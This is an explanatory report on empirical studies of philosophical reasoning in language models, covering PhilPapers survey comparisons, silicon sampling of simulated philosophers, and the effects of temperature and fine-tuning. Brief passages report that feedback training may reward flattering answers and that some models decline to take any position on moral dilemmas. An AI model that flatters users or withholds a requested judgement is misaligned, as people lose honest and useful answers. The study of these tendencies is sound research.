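# Empirical studies of philosophical reasoning in language models and what they show about philosophy

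## What are these studies trying to find out?

Large language models are the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Over the past few years, researchers have begun to test them on philosophical questions, such as whether free will exists, what knowledge is, and when it is wrong to let someone die. One purpose is to learn about the models. A model that writes a competent page on free will may be reasoning about the question or reassembling what philosophers have written, and a reader can hardly tell which from the page alone. The studies also bear on philosophy itself, because researchers can't score a philosophical answer without deciding what makes one good, and philosophers have never agreed on that.

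People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their builders and users would want, have a practical interest in the results of these studies. Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, argues that AI systems will have to extend human concepts to unfamiliar situations, which is much of what philosophers do, and must be both able and disposed to do it in ways people would endorse on reflection. In June 2026, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about the subject, discussed with the research organisation Forethought whether AI systems' skill in philosophy will inevitably lag behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science.

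### How developers train a language model

A language model is a large network of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called its weight, and training adjusts these weights. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the network text, much of it from the internet, and have it predict each next token (a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark). When the prediction is poor, an algorithm changes the weights so that the token that really came next would have been more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts, pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples and runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

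During pre-training, a model learns whatever helps it predict text, including some philosophy, without being given an explicit list of facts or rules of inference. For example, it cannot reliably continue the sentence "Kant held that lying is always" unless its weights contain some information about Kant. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) assume that the training text contains both good and bad philosophical reasoning. A good predictor must be able to continue both, so pre-training alone gives no strong reason to expect good reasoning from the model.

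Pre-training produces a base model, which does little more than continue text. Given an essay question about free will, it might write the essay, or it might write more essay questions. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts or preferences. In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model examples of the output they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program, rather than a person, checks the model's answer to a mathematics problem or runs its code, and rewards output that passes.

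Human feedback can be a poor guide to good philosophy, since people may prefer an answer because it flatters them or sounds balanced. Cooper and colleagues considered whether a more capable model might judge arguments worse than a less capable one if its developers had trained it harder to please. They also thought safety training might make a model worse at questioning widely accepted ideas, which they consider an essential philosophical skill. A cautious, even-handed answer about abortion may therefore reflect a company's fine-tuning choices and be poor evidence of how well the model can reason.

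Developers have also trained many recent models to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before answering. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these reasoning systems have made significant progress in mathematics, logic puzzles and structured scientific questions, where someone can check the steps.

### Prompts and temperature

A prompt is the text that a user or researcher gives the model. Besides the question, it may include a passage to discuss, a list of permitted answers, or an instruction to reply as a professional philosopher would. Researchers can only observe how a model answers a particular prompt, so part of any result may be due to the prompt's wording.

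Part of it may also be due to chance. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting, T, controls how uneven the draw is. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a researcher wants a one-word verdict on whether a person would survive teleportation, and the only live candidates are "yes", with a score of 2, and "no", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1 the model answers yes about 73% of the time. At 0.2 the figure is over 99%, and at 1.4 it falls to 67%. The weights are the same throughout.

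The University of New Mexico's *The temperature parameter* (2026), a teaching page, shows how temperature affects real output. It gives three replies from one model at each setting to a request for an unconventional name for a cat. At 0.2 all three were versions of "Sir Whiskerflame"; at 1.4 they included "SpaghettiOs" and "Zorblax". When the model was asked for the documented origin of a Japanese religious name, the core of the answer stayed correct at every setting. Two prompts and one model are limited evidence, but they suggest that temperature matters more when a question allows many replies, as philosophical questions usually do.

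A study that asks each question once, at an ordinary temperature, records only one of the answers the model might have given. Researchers have often avoided this by setting the temperature at or near 0, so that the model picks the most probable token every time. This gives steadier answers but hides how close the runner-up was: a model that leans 51 to 49 towards "yes" looks the same as one that leans 99 to 1. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, also warns in its documentation that results are not fully deterministic even at 0. On models newer than Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's interface rejects any value other than 1.0, according to Pozo Ramos's *temperature*, a glossary entry for programmers from October 2026. Anyone who wants to repeat an older experiment on these models has to ask each question many times and count the answers.

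### Questions without an answer key

Cooper and colleagues call a question "conceptual" if we can't realistically get a true answer to check against and have no widely accepted method for settling it, but can still make progress by considering and debating arguments. Utilitarianism, for example, holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. No one can describe an experiment or proof that would generally be accepted as settling whether this is true. Yet supporters and opponents agree that certain objections are serious and that others miss the point, and philosophy textbooks consist largely of such arguments.

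A question can stay open for a very long time without being conceptual. One example is whether there is a fast method for splitting large numbers into their prime factors, where "fast" has an exact mathematical definition. Mathematicians agree that the question would be settled by either a method with a proof that it is fast or a proof that no such method exists. Cooper and colleagues also class the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was unproved when they wrote, as non-conceptual. Many practical subjects raise both kinds of question. Whether a set of requirements for a voting system is self-contradictory is a matter for proof, but which requirements a fair system ought to meet is a conceptual question.

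Conceptual questions lack ground truth, an independently known correct answer to score a response against. In mathematics and coding, researchers use ground truth to measure models, and developers use it to improve them through the verifiable rewards described above. Neither is possible in most of philosophy.

A riddle in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates why philosophical arguments are hard to grade. A model without a chain of thought answered "a sugar cube" and then justified that answer line by line, in confident and fluent prose. The correct answer is a coffee bean, and a reader who knows this sees at once that the justification is worthless. An argument about free will has no known answer to check it against, so the grader has to think the argument through to find any fault.

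Expert opinion is the natural substitute, but philosophers disagree on most of the large questions, and even a consensus can be wrong. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of logical positivism, roughly the doctrine that a statement is meaningless unless logic or observation could verify it. Serious philosophers once believed it, but hardly any do now. A test that scored models on whether they agreed with the leading philosophers of Vienna in 1930 would have rewarded them for sharing that mistake.

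Another problem is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions or discussion of their answers. In mathematics, an examiner can avoid this by writing a new problem and solving it. This is harder in philosophy, because a new problem comes without a solution, and the famous problems have decades of published discussion that was probably in the training data.

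### What would count as doing philosophy well

Anyone who devises a test of philosophical ability takes a position in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is, what its methods are, and what makes philosophical reasoning good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphilosophy* adopts Morris Lazerowitz's definition, "the investigation of the nature of philosophy". Others define metaphilosophy as philosophy applied to itself, or as an inquiry that comes after philosophy and replaces it.

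Rival views of philosophy would lead to different marks for the same answer. Bertrand Russell held that sound philosophy begins with the analysis of propositions, and he used logic to find their real form. Ludwig Wittgenstein, in his later work, regarded philosophy as a kind of therapy for the illusions that ordinary philosophising produces. Richard Rorty thought philosophers should shape their work to promote their social and political goals. Suppose a model has to say whether a thief could have acted otherwise. Russell would presumably look for a careful analysis of "could have", whereas Wittgenstein might have given the top mark to a reply that made the question stop seeming like a problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that anyone who holds a philosophical view is committed, often without noticing, to some metaphilosophy that allows for it. Likewise, researchers who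 score a model by how often it sides with the majority of philosophers have assumed that the majority is some guide to good philosophy.

Philosophical competence is the ability to reason well about philosophical questions, including new ones, rather than reproduce what philosophers have written. Given the disagreement just described, any list of its parts is provisional, but an old example helps to draw one up. Carlsmith describes how a philosopher may propose that knowledge is justified true belief, then test the proposal on unusual cases. In one such case, a woman reads the time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true, and she has a good reason for it, but most people hesitate to say that she knows the time.

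Someone competent in this debate knows the positions philosophers have taken. They can draw distinctions, such as the one between having good reasons and being right by luck. They can find objections, such as the stopped clock, and judge arguments, including the many attempts to repair the proposal. If no repair works, they revise their view because of the objection rather than to please the other person. They can also handle new problems, such as a case about knowledge that nobody has yet discussed. This last ability matters most for language models. Stopped clocks are a stock example in writing about knowledge, so a correct verdict on the woman could come from recall alone.

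Competent people can still disagree. Carlsmith explains that philosophers usually give intuitions about cases real but limited weight, and may discard one to save an attractive principle. They aim at a "reflective equilibrium", a state in which intuitions and principles fit together as well as possible, and different people can end up in different ones. Bentham's Bulldog therefore proposes that philosophers who grade AI systems should judge the quality of the reasoning rather than whether they share the conclusion, but adds that a wild enough conclusion is itself a sign that the reasoning went wrong. The same post ranks current models above most undergraduates and below doctoral students, though this is one reader's impression and not a measurement. It also raises the possibility that the ideal follower of Kant is neither better nor worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian, in which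 case competence could keep growing without ever leading to the truth. If so, even a perfect test of competence would not show whether a model's answers are right.

### The kinds of evidence

With no answer key for most questions, researchers have looked for indirect signs of competence, and they have collected seven kinds:

- They put survey questions that professional philosophers have answered to a model, and count how often the model agrees with them.
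- They have a model answer in place of many individual philosophers, and compare the spread of its answers with the spread of real opinion.
- They show experts passages by a philosopher and by a model, and see whether the experts can pick out the philosopher's.
- They reword a question, or let the questioner lean to one side, and check whether the model's answer stays the same.
- They set problems from the corners of philosophy where answers are checkable, such as what a particular theory recommends in a particular case.
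- They ask a model to rate arguments or objections, and compare its ratings with those of experts.
- They ask experts whether philosophical writing by a model has any value to them.

These signs differ a good deal in what they could establish. A model could agree with most philosophers by recalling what they wrote, but recall would be of little use in finding the flaw in a new argument. We would expect any competent reasoner to give stable answers, but a model could also do so without reasoning, by replying "yes" to everything.

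## Do models give the same answers as professional philosophers?

The simplest way to compare a model with philosophers is to ask it questions that many of them have already answered. David Bourget and David Chalmers collected such answers in the PhilPapers Surveys of 2009 and 2020, and several people have since put the same questions to language models. On most questions, the models choose the most popular answer among philosophers. This is weaker evidence of philosophical ability than it may seem, partly because the typical philosopher chooses the most popular answer much less often than the models do.

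### The PhilPapers Surveys

In 2009, Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 931 philosophers from 99 departments in the English-speaking world and continental Europe, using 30 questions. For their second survey, reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), they invited 7,685 philosophers from a much wider range of departments, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. Everyone received 40 main questions and at least 10 from a list of 60 more specialised ones.

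Most questions named two to four positions, as in "God: theism or atheism?" Respondents could accept a position or lean towards it. They could also endorse several positions, write in an alternative, skip the question or say that they did not know the issue well enough to answer. The published percentages combine those who accept a position with those who lean towards it, and exclude those who skipped the question or said they did not know enough. Anyone who endorsed two positions counts towards both.

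| Question | Leading answer | Other named answers | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an external world that we can know about? | Yes (non-sceptical realism), 79.5% | Idealism, 6.6%; scepticism, 5.4% | 9.8% |
| Is there a God? | Atheism, 66.9% | Theism, 18.9% | 14.0% |
| Do we have free will? | Yes, and it is compatible with determinism, 59.2% | Yes, and it is not compatible, 18.8%; no, 11.2% | 11.4% |
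| Is the mind physical? | Yes, 51.9% | No, 32.1% | 15.9% |
| Do abstract objects, such as numbers, exist? | No (nominalism), 41.9% | Yes (Platonism), 38.4% | 19.7% |
| Does a person survive a teletransporter that rebuilds them from new matter? | No, 40.1% | Yes, 35.2% | 24.8% |
| Newcomb's problem: take one box or two? | Two, 39.0% | One, 31.2% | 30.2% |

In Newcomb's problem, you can take either an opaque box alone or both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. People who take both boxes point out that the contents can no longer change, so taking both always gets you $1,000 more, while people who take one point out that one-boxers nearly always get $1 million.

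Close results like the last three are common. The leading answer has more than 70% support on only four of 39 main questions, and less than 50% on sixteen. This count excludes one other main question, about philosophical methods, because respondents could approve of as many methods as they liked.

### Four early models in December 2022

The earliest of these comparisons, Smirnov's *What does AI believe in?*, is now mainly of historical interest. In December 2022, Smirnov put the 30 questions of the 2009 survey to four OpenAI models, the strongest of which was text-davinci-003. He listed the possible stances on each topic and asked which was "more persuasive". If a model would not choose, he asked which was "more rationally justified". He reports one answer to each wording, so we can't tell how often a model would have answered differently if asked again.

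By Smirnov's count, text-davinci-003 matched the philosophers on 53% of the 30 questions. He names ten shared views, including compatibilism about free will and physicalism about the mind, but these cover only a third of the questions. The other matches seem to come mainly from questions where no position had a clear lead among philosophers and the model declined to choose, such as those on the nature of time and the best general theory of ethics. Smirnov also gives a figure of 90%, but it counts a match whenever either side had no definite answer, so a model that refused every question would score 100%.

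The model's answers clearly differed from philosophers' on three questions. It answered that aesthetic value is subjective, and it favoured an epistemic theory of truth, on which truth depends in some way on what we could know or justify. The third question was about philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that are physically just like us but have no consciousness. Philosophers most often call them conceivable but not possible, whereas the model called them inconceivable. It gave this answer after Smirnov revised the question. The original question said only "zombies", and the model chose "metaphysically possible", apparently interpreting the word as the undead.

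Smirnov concluded that each model had a plausible "cognitive style" and that the more complex models came closer to the philosophers. For instance, the weakest model, text-babbage-001, preferred theism to atheism. But on most of the questions where that model favored one option, it chose the one listed first, and "theism" was listed before "atheism", so its answer may only reflect the order of the options. Smirnov called the data speculative and warned that a change of wording might change the answer.

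### Five chatbots in January 2025

Two years later, Satron, a user of the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, tried a different way of dealing with refusals. For *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, Satron asked DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Grok-2, "How would you answer these philosophical questions if you had opinions on them?" The hypothetical wording let a model answer without claiming to have opinions. All five took sides on almost every question, although Claude and Gemini sometimes combined two positions. The post gives one set of answers per model and does not mention repeated runs.

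All five models endorsed compatibilism about free will, physicalism about the mind and moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. All five also endorsed diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Each of these is the most common view among philosophers too, but only 52% to 63% of philosophers hold it.

GPT-4o gave the philosophers' leading answer on 30 of the 39 questions, and Grok-2 did so on 32. They mostly disagreed with it on questions where philosophers are closely divided. Four of the five models accepted Platonism about abstract objects, and four took one box in Newcomb's problem. GPT-4o disagreed with a clearer majority in a variant of the trolley case, where the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge. It would push him, while 56% of philosophers would not and 22% would.

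### Newer models and larger studies

David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University's London campus, gave the 2020 survey to a range of frontier models. He found that the models often agreed with each other on questions that divide philosophers, which surprised him because companies market models such as Claude and Grok as ideologically different. The university's summary of the results, *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, doesn't give an agreement rate, the prompt, the number of runs or a rule for refusals, so it shows the direction of the findings but not their size.

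The models also favoured vegetarianism or veganism over eating meat. Bourget and Chalmers found that philosophers were almost evenly split, with 44.9% accepting or leaning towards vegetarianism or veganism and 48.0% towards omnivorism. Philosophers who object to eating meat probably write about it more often than those who see nothing wrong with it, so objections would be over-represented in the training text. This could explain the models' preference, though Freeborn wonders whether they are showing solidarity with other non-human agents.

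Freeborn adds that the models' views tend to match those of "Bayesian rationalists", who treat beliefs as probabilities to update on evidence, and of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The post *The AIs seem like EAs* reports a small test with similar results. Ten versions of recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, were asked where they would donate some money. Eight put global health first, and six mentioned risks from AI. The mentions of AI risk are stronger evidence, because many donors who have never heard of effective altruism also care about global health.

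In a larger 2026 study, *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen asked eight models 42 forced-choice questions, ten times each, about topics such as free will, God, the source of morality and what reality consists of. On around half of the 119 possible positions, the models agreed completely, with either every model endorsing the position on every run or none ever doing so. This supports Freeborn's observation with better methods, but nobody has given this survey to a human sample, so it can't show whether the models resemble philosophers. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also caution that the models are not independent of one another, because they share training data and methods. Eight models agreeing on compatibilism is therefore much weaker support for it than eight people agreeing after thinking about it separately.

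The closest large comparison with experts comes from economics. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) tested 15 models on 885 propositions that a panel of leading economists had judged between 2011 and 2026. The models' answers usually pointed in the same direction as the expert consensus. They did worse where the economists were divided and where there was little training data on the topic. If philosophy is similar, we should expect models to agree closely with philosophers about the external world and much less about Newcomb's problem. The five chatbots' answers roughly fit this pattern.

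### Agreeing with the majority is not resembling a philosopher

Suppose a survey has ten questions with two options each, and 60% of philosophers favour the leading answer on every question. A model that always picks the leading answer agrees with the majority on all ten questions, while a philosopher chosen at random agrees on about six.

If each philosopher's answers to the ten questions are independent, few philosophers would match the model's perfect score. With 60% choosing the leading answer to each question, only 0.6¹⁰ of them, or about one in 165, would choose it every time. The score therefore doesn't show that the model thinks just like a philosopher.

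The model would also agree with philosophers more than they agree with one another. Two philosophers chosen at random give the same answer to a question if both are in the majority or both are in the minority, which has a probability of

0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.

The two philosophers would therefore agree with each other on about five questions in ten, while the model would agree with each of them on about six. So even when models are scored by their average agreement with individual philosophers, a model gets a higher score by always picking the popular answer.

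Philosophers' views are correlated. An atheist, for example, is more likely than a theist to think that the mind is physical. This makes some combinations of views more common than the calculation implies, but GPT-4o and Grok-2 still chose the leading answer more often than a typical respondent would. In the 2020 figures, the leading answer has 53% support on average across the 39 main questions, so a typical respondent would give it about 21 times. GPT-4o gave it 30 times and Grok-2 gave it 32 times.

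Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, had a model stand in for many individual philosophers and found that its answers varied less than the real philosophers' answers do.

### How the format and the training shape the answers

Bourget and Chalmers gave philosophers several alternatives to picking a single option, and many used them. On the best general theory of ethics, 15% endorsed a combination of the options. On Newcomb's problem, 30% of those counted gave some answer other than one box or two. A researcher who makes a model pick a single option is comparing its answers with those of people who didn't have to. Models also answer questions that a human might skip for lack of expertise. If models are allowed to refuse, the researcher has to decide how to count the refusals. In Smirnov's test, that decision alone moved the score from 53% to 90%.

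Refusals and disclaimers partly result from how developers train assistants. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), models often prefaced their replies to moral dilemmas by saying that they had no personal preferences, but then reached broadly similar conclusions. Mistral sometimes explained the logic of each alternative but would not choose. The study attributes this behavior to a trained "service persona" that can be hard to separate from the moral analysis. Satron's hypothetical wording avoids the disclaimers, but the answers still come from a model trained to be an agreeable assistant.

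Lopez-Sola and colleagues found some direct evidence that this training can change survey answers. They gave two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B a psychological questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The version with only pre-training scored within the normal human range on three of the four scales, and just below it on "enticing". The version that Meta had then fine-tuned to be an assistant scored below the human range on "good", "safe" and "alive". The study compared only one pair of models, and the questionnaire was not about academic philosophy. But both versions had learned from the same pre-training text, so the difference must come from what Meta did afterwards. Training of this kind could also explain a model's physicalism.

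When Lopez-Sola and colleagues added the instruction "You are a philosopher", it had no effect on the four scales and changed relatively few of the model's answers to the 42 worldview questions. The biggest change was towards a spiritualist view of reality. Most professional philosophers probably don't hold that view, since 52% of them are physicalists and fewer than 7% are idealists. The instruction may have brought out a popular image of the philosopher rather than the views of professionals.

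Some of the agreement may also arise because models learned the leading answers from the survey itself, whose results have been online for years and widely discussed. Freeborn adds that a model's stance may be unstable because the model is playing a role the prompt suggests, and that the stance may shift under pressure from the user. For these reasons he hesitates to call the stances "beliefs". He does think the surveys show which philosophical positions models express in ordinary conversation. This seems right, and it is useful to know if millions of people are asking chatbots about morality.

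### Views and the reasons for them

A survey records which view someone holds, but philosophical ability shows mainly in the reasons they can give. The five chatbots explained each answer in a sentence or so, and some of these explanations show how little a choice of view can reveal about the ability to give reasons for it.

Gemini 1.5 was the only model to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which is the leading answer among philosophers. It argued that taking one box assumes that the predictor's past prediction affects the present outcome, which it thought unlikely. But the prediction does affect the outcome, because it determines whether the opaque box has a million dollars in it. Two-boxers instead deny that your present choice can affect the past prediction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took one box because people who reason that way tend to end up better off, which is the standard argument for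 doing so. If we scored the two models' answers by agreement with philosophers, Gemini would still score higher than Claude on this problem.

A similar problem arises when we compare a model's answers to different questions. GPT-4o answered that personal identity depends on psychological continuity and doesn't necessarily require the same body, which is the most popular view among philosophers, with 44% support. It also gave the most popular answer about the teletransporter, that a person who uses it dies even if the new body behaves in the same way. Yet the traveller who steps out has all the memories and character traits of the one who stepped in, so the psychological view naturally suggests that the person has survived. The two answers could perhaps be reconciled if survival requires an unbroken stream of consciousness, but GPT-4o did not state this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Grok-2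 combined the psychological view with survival, which is easier to reconcile but matches the philosophers' answers less well.

No more than 44% of the philosophers support either answer, so the two groups of supporters need not overlap much, and the philosophers as a group are not being inconsistent. But anyone who takes the most popular answer to every question may end up with views that hardly any philosopher holds together and that may even be incoherent.

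### Could expert opinion serve as the answer key?

A defender of these comparisons might accept all of this and still say that expert opinion is the closest thing philosophy has to an answer key. Philosophers have spent years studying the objections to each position, so a newcomer who disagrees with most of them has most likely missed something. We rely on experts for the same reason in other subjects where we can't check the answer ourselves.

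This argument works best if philosophers' opinions tend to move towards the truth over time. Bourget and Chalmers considered whether their results could be a guide to the truth for this reason, but didn't claim that they are, because it is unclear whether philosophy converges on the truth. They defend the survey more modestly, as a record for future historians and as a check on what philosophers say about each other's views.

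Whether a model agrees with professional philosophers can depend on which survey it is compared with. In the 2009 survey, the leading answer to the teletransporter question was that the traveller survives, but in 2020 it was that the traveller dies. The model text-davinci-003 answered "survival", which matched the leading answer in 2009 but would not match the one in 2020. Bourget and Chalmers caution against comparing the two sets of main results directly, because the second survey covered a broader population and made it easier to give several answers. Hardly any philosophers may have changed their minds between the surveys.

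Specialists sometimes differ from the profession as a whole, too. Support for vegetarianism or veganism is 44.9% among all respondents and 48.7% among those who work on normative ethics, the study of what makes acts right or wrong. Bourget and Chalmers also cite an earlier study by Schwitzgebel and colleagues, in which 60% of ethicists rated eating meat negatively, compared with 45% of other philosophers. So if a model rejects eating meat, its answer differs from the most common one in the survey but may match that of the people who have studied the question most.

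Even people who have thought about decision theory, the study of rational choice, for years disagree about it. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a commentary on the survey, raises the question of why academic decision theorists and those who write on LessWrong disagree so much. LessWrong users often discuss Newcomb's problem, and one-boxing is popular there. When four out of five chatbots take one box, they may be copying the forum, or they may have found its arguments better. We can't tell which from the survey, and a researcher who marks one-boxing as wrong is taking the academics' side.

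The survey also leaves out much of philosophy. Bourget and Chalmers say they could not find suitable questions from non-Western and non-analytic traditions, and they acknowledge a bias towards traditional issues in English-language philosophy. A model might score lower for answering as a well-trained Buddhist philosopher would.

The defender's argument is strongest for the few questions on which philosophers largely agree. Four in five philosophers think we can know something about the external world, so if a model's answer was that we can't, we would have good reason to examine its argument closely. The argument might be an original case for scepticism, but it would more likely contain a mistake. On Newcomb's problem, the leading answer has only 39% support, so a different answer from a model would give us almost no reason to suspect a mistake.

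## Do models reproduce the way philosophers disagree?

A model that answers the PhilPapers questions in its own voice gives one set of answers, mostly the popular ones. To study disagreement, researchers have a model play many different philosophers and compare the answers with those of real philosophers. The averages are often close, but the simulated philosophers agree with each other much more than real ones do.

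### How silicon sampling works

In silicon sampling, researchers give a model the profiles of real people and use its answers in place of theirs. Social scientists developed the method as a cheap substitute for surveys. In an early study, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the profiles of American voters, and its answers reproduced many of the links between the voters' backgrounds and their political opinions.

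Shi and Haupt applied the method to 277 professional philosophers who have public profiles on the website PhilPeople. It works in four steps:

1. The prompt begins "You are a professional philosopher at", followed by the philosopher's institution. It then gives their doctorate, up to five specialisms and up to eight other interests, but not their name.
2. The prompt adds one of the 100 questions from the 2020 PhilPapers Survey with its permitted answers, and tells the model to reply with its choice and nothing else.
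3. The researchers turn the answer into a number. Rejecting a position counts as 0, leaning against it as 0.25, being agnostic as 0.5, leaning towards it as 0.75 and accepting it as 1. If a question has several options, they track the score of only one.
4. Once the model has answered for everyone, the researchers have a table with a row for each simulated philosopher and a column for each question. They compare it with the same table for the real philosophers, which contains 5,281 answers.

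Shi and Haupt did this with seven models: GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, three small open models, and their own fine-tuned version of one of the small models, Llama 3.1 8B.

### How much the simulated philosophers disagree

For each question, Shi and Haupt calculated the variance of the answers, or their average squared distance from the mean. The variance averaged 0.062 across questions for the real philosophers and between 0.026 and 0.043 for the models. Shi and Haupt call this shortfall in disagreement "heterogeneity collapse."

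The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 0.25 for the real philosophers and about 0.16 for GPT-5.1. It is on the same scale as the answers, where 0.25 is one step, such as from "agnostic" to "lean towards".

Suppose everyone leans either towards a view or against it. A standard deviation of 0.25 then means an even split, while 0.16 means that about 88% lean one way and 12% the other. The last column of the table gives the equivalent split for each group.

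| Respondents | Variance per question | Standard deviation | Equivalent split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real philosophers | 0.062 | 0.25 | 53 to 47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 | 0.21 | 78 to 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.20 | 79 to 21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.029 | 0.17 | 87 to 13 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.028 | 0.17 | 87 to 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.028 | 0.17 | 87 to 13 |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.16 | 88 to 12 |
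| GPT-5.1 | 0.026 | 0.16 | 88 to 12 |

Even Claude, which came closest to the real philosophers, showed no variation on ten of the questions, including why the universe seems fine-tuned for life.

Of the 27,700 possible answers from 277 philosophers to 100 questions, 80.9% are missing, which leaves an average of about 53 per question. Philosophers tend to skip questions outside their expertise, so those who answer may have firmer views, and firm views on opposite sides raise the variance. The models, however, also answered for philosophers who had skipped the question. A fairer comparison would include a model's answer only where the real philosopher also answered.

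Between 30% and 64% of the cells in the models' tables are also empty. Shi and Haupt attribute these gaps to refusals and unreadable replies, but they also report that every reply from the three commercial models was readable, and more than half of the cells for those models are empty. The coding may explain some of the gaps. If a simulated philosopher accepts one option without mentioning the one that Shi and Haupt track, the cell may be left empty, and some disagreement would go uncounted.

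On their project page, Shi and Haupt code the answers somewhat differently and get a variance of 0.071 for the real philosophers and 0.020 to 0.040 for the models. The gap is larger with this coding, so the models do seem to vary less than the philosophers, though how much less depends on how the answers are coded.

### Would a higher temperature restore the disagreement?

Shi and Haupt ran the models at temperature 0, which could hide what the models have learned about disagreement among philosophers. If a model correctly assigns a 60% probability to philosophers with a certain profile accepting physicalism, it will answer "accept" for all of them at temperature 0.

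The less a profile reveals about a person's opinions, the more disagreement disappears in this way. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Hu and Collier that traits such as gender, age and education explain less than 10% of the variance in people's answers on most subjective tasks. If philosophers' profiles were equally uninformative, an ideal forecaster who gave the average score for each profile would produce less than a tenth of the real variance. All seven models produced far more than that. Low variance at temperature 0 therefore does not by itself show that a model misunderstands how philosophers disagree.

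Shi and Haupt leave higher temperatures to future work, but researchers have used them to simulate surveys of the general public. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) had GPT-5.4 play each of 2,012 Singaporeans 30 times at a temperature of 1. Across 27 questions, 19 of them about ethics, the model's answers had on average only about 24% of the real standard deviation. The model's average answers were moderately accurate. But on seven of the ethical questions, including those about theft and bribery, the simulated people all chose "never justifiable", while the real Singaporeans varied. On homosexuality, which divides Singaporeans, the model's answers had about 70% of the real spread.

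In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), changing the temperature between 0 and 1.5 also made no difference beyond noise. This is unsurprising if a model strongly favors one answer, because an answer with a probability of 99% will still come up about 99 times in 100 at a temperature of 1.

A high enough temperature does add variety, but the answers may vary at random, whereas a philosopher who rejects free will today will probably still reject it next week. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found that raising the temperature, asking for diversity and inventing backstories mostly added noise. With these methods, the people simulated by one family of models were only 33% to 59% as consistent as real people who answer the same questions again ten days later.

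In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), however, lower temperatures made the predicted averages less accurate. Temperature 0 probably also exaggerates the collapse among Shi and Haupt's simulated philosophers, but the Singaporean results make it unlikely that the temperature is the whole cause.

### Specialists who fit the stereotype

Simulated philosophers' views can also be linked to their backgrounds in ways that real philosophers' views are not. Shi and Haupt measured how strongly philosophers' backgrounds predict their views using correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no link. Among the 1,785 respondents to the 2020 survey, the strongest correlation between a background trait and a view was 0.29.

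Among GPT-5.1's philosophers, the link between specialising in the philosophy of biology and holding a biological view of personal identity was 0.93. On this view, a person is a living organism and survives as long as the organism does. The 2020 survey shows no significant link between the specialism and the view. The model may simply have matched the word "biology" with the word "biological".

The models exaggerated other links that do exist among philosophers. In the 2020 survey, support for an Aristotelian account of practical reason was 26 percentage points higher among specialists in ancient philosophy than among other philosophers. In the models' answers, the gap averaged 69 points. About 78% of real philosophers of religion are theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers, and Shi and Haupt count GPT-5.1's correlation of 0.88 between theism and specializing in philosophy of religion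 as an accurate reflection of this. But with a correlation that high, GPT-5.1's answers can include few atheists who study religion or theists who study something else.

This part of the study holds up fairly well because the full survey supports it. Data from the 277 philosophers alone couldn't support it, since they include fewer than five specialists in each field where Shi and Haupt suspect a false link. The exaggeration seems to affect only certain links. Across all pairings of a trait with a view, correlations were slightly weaker on average for the models (0.08 to 0.09) than for the real philosophers (0.10). However, with about 53 answers per question, chance alone would produce an average of roughly 0.1.

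In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026) tested two open models on American survey data and found no clear overall improvement from giving them profiles with several traits. For some under-represented groups, the extra traits distorted the answers.

### Which views go together

Among the real philosophers, physicalism about the mind and atheism correlate at about 0.52. To see whether the models reproduce such links, Shi and Haupt built a correlation matrix for each group, a table that shows how closely the answers to each pair of questions go together.

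Shi and Haupt then checked whether the pairs of questions that were highly correlated in the human grid were also highly correlated in each model's grid. A perfect match would score 1. Claude scored highest, at 0.156, and two of the small models scored lowest, at 0.041. To test whether such weak matches could be due to chance, they shuffled the questions in one grid 1,000 times and counted how often the shuffled grid matched the other at least as closely. Every model except Qwen did better than chance.

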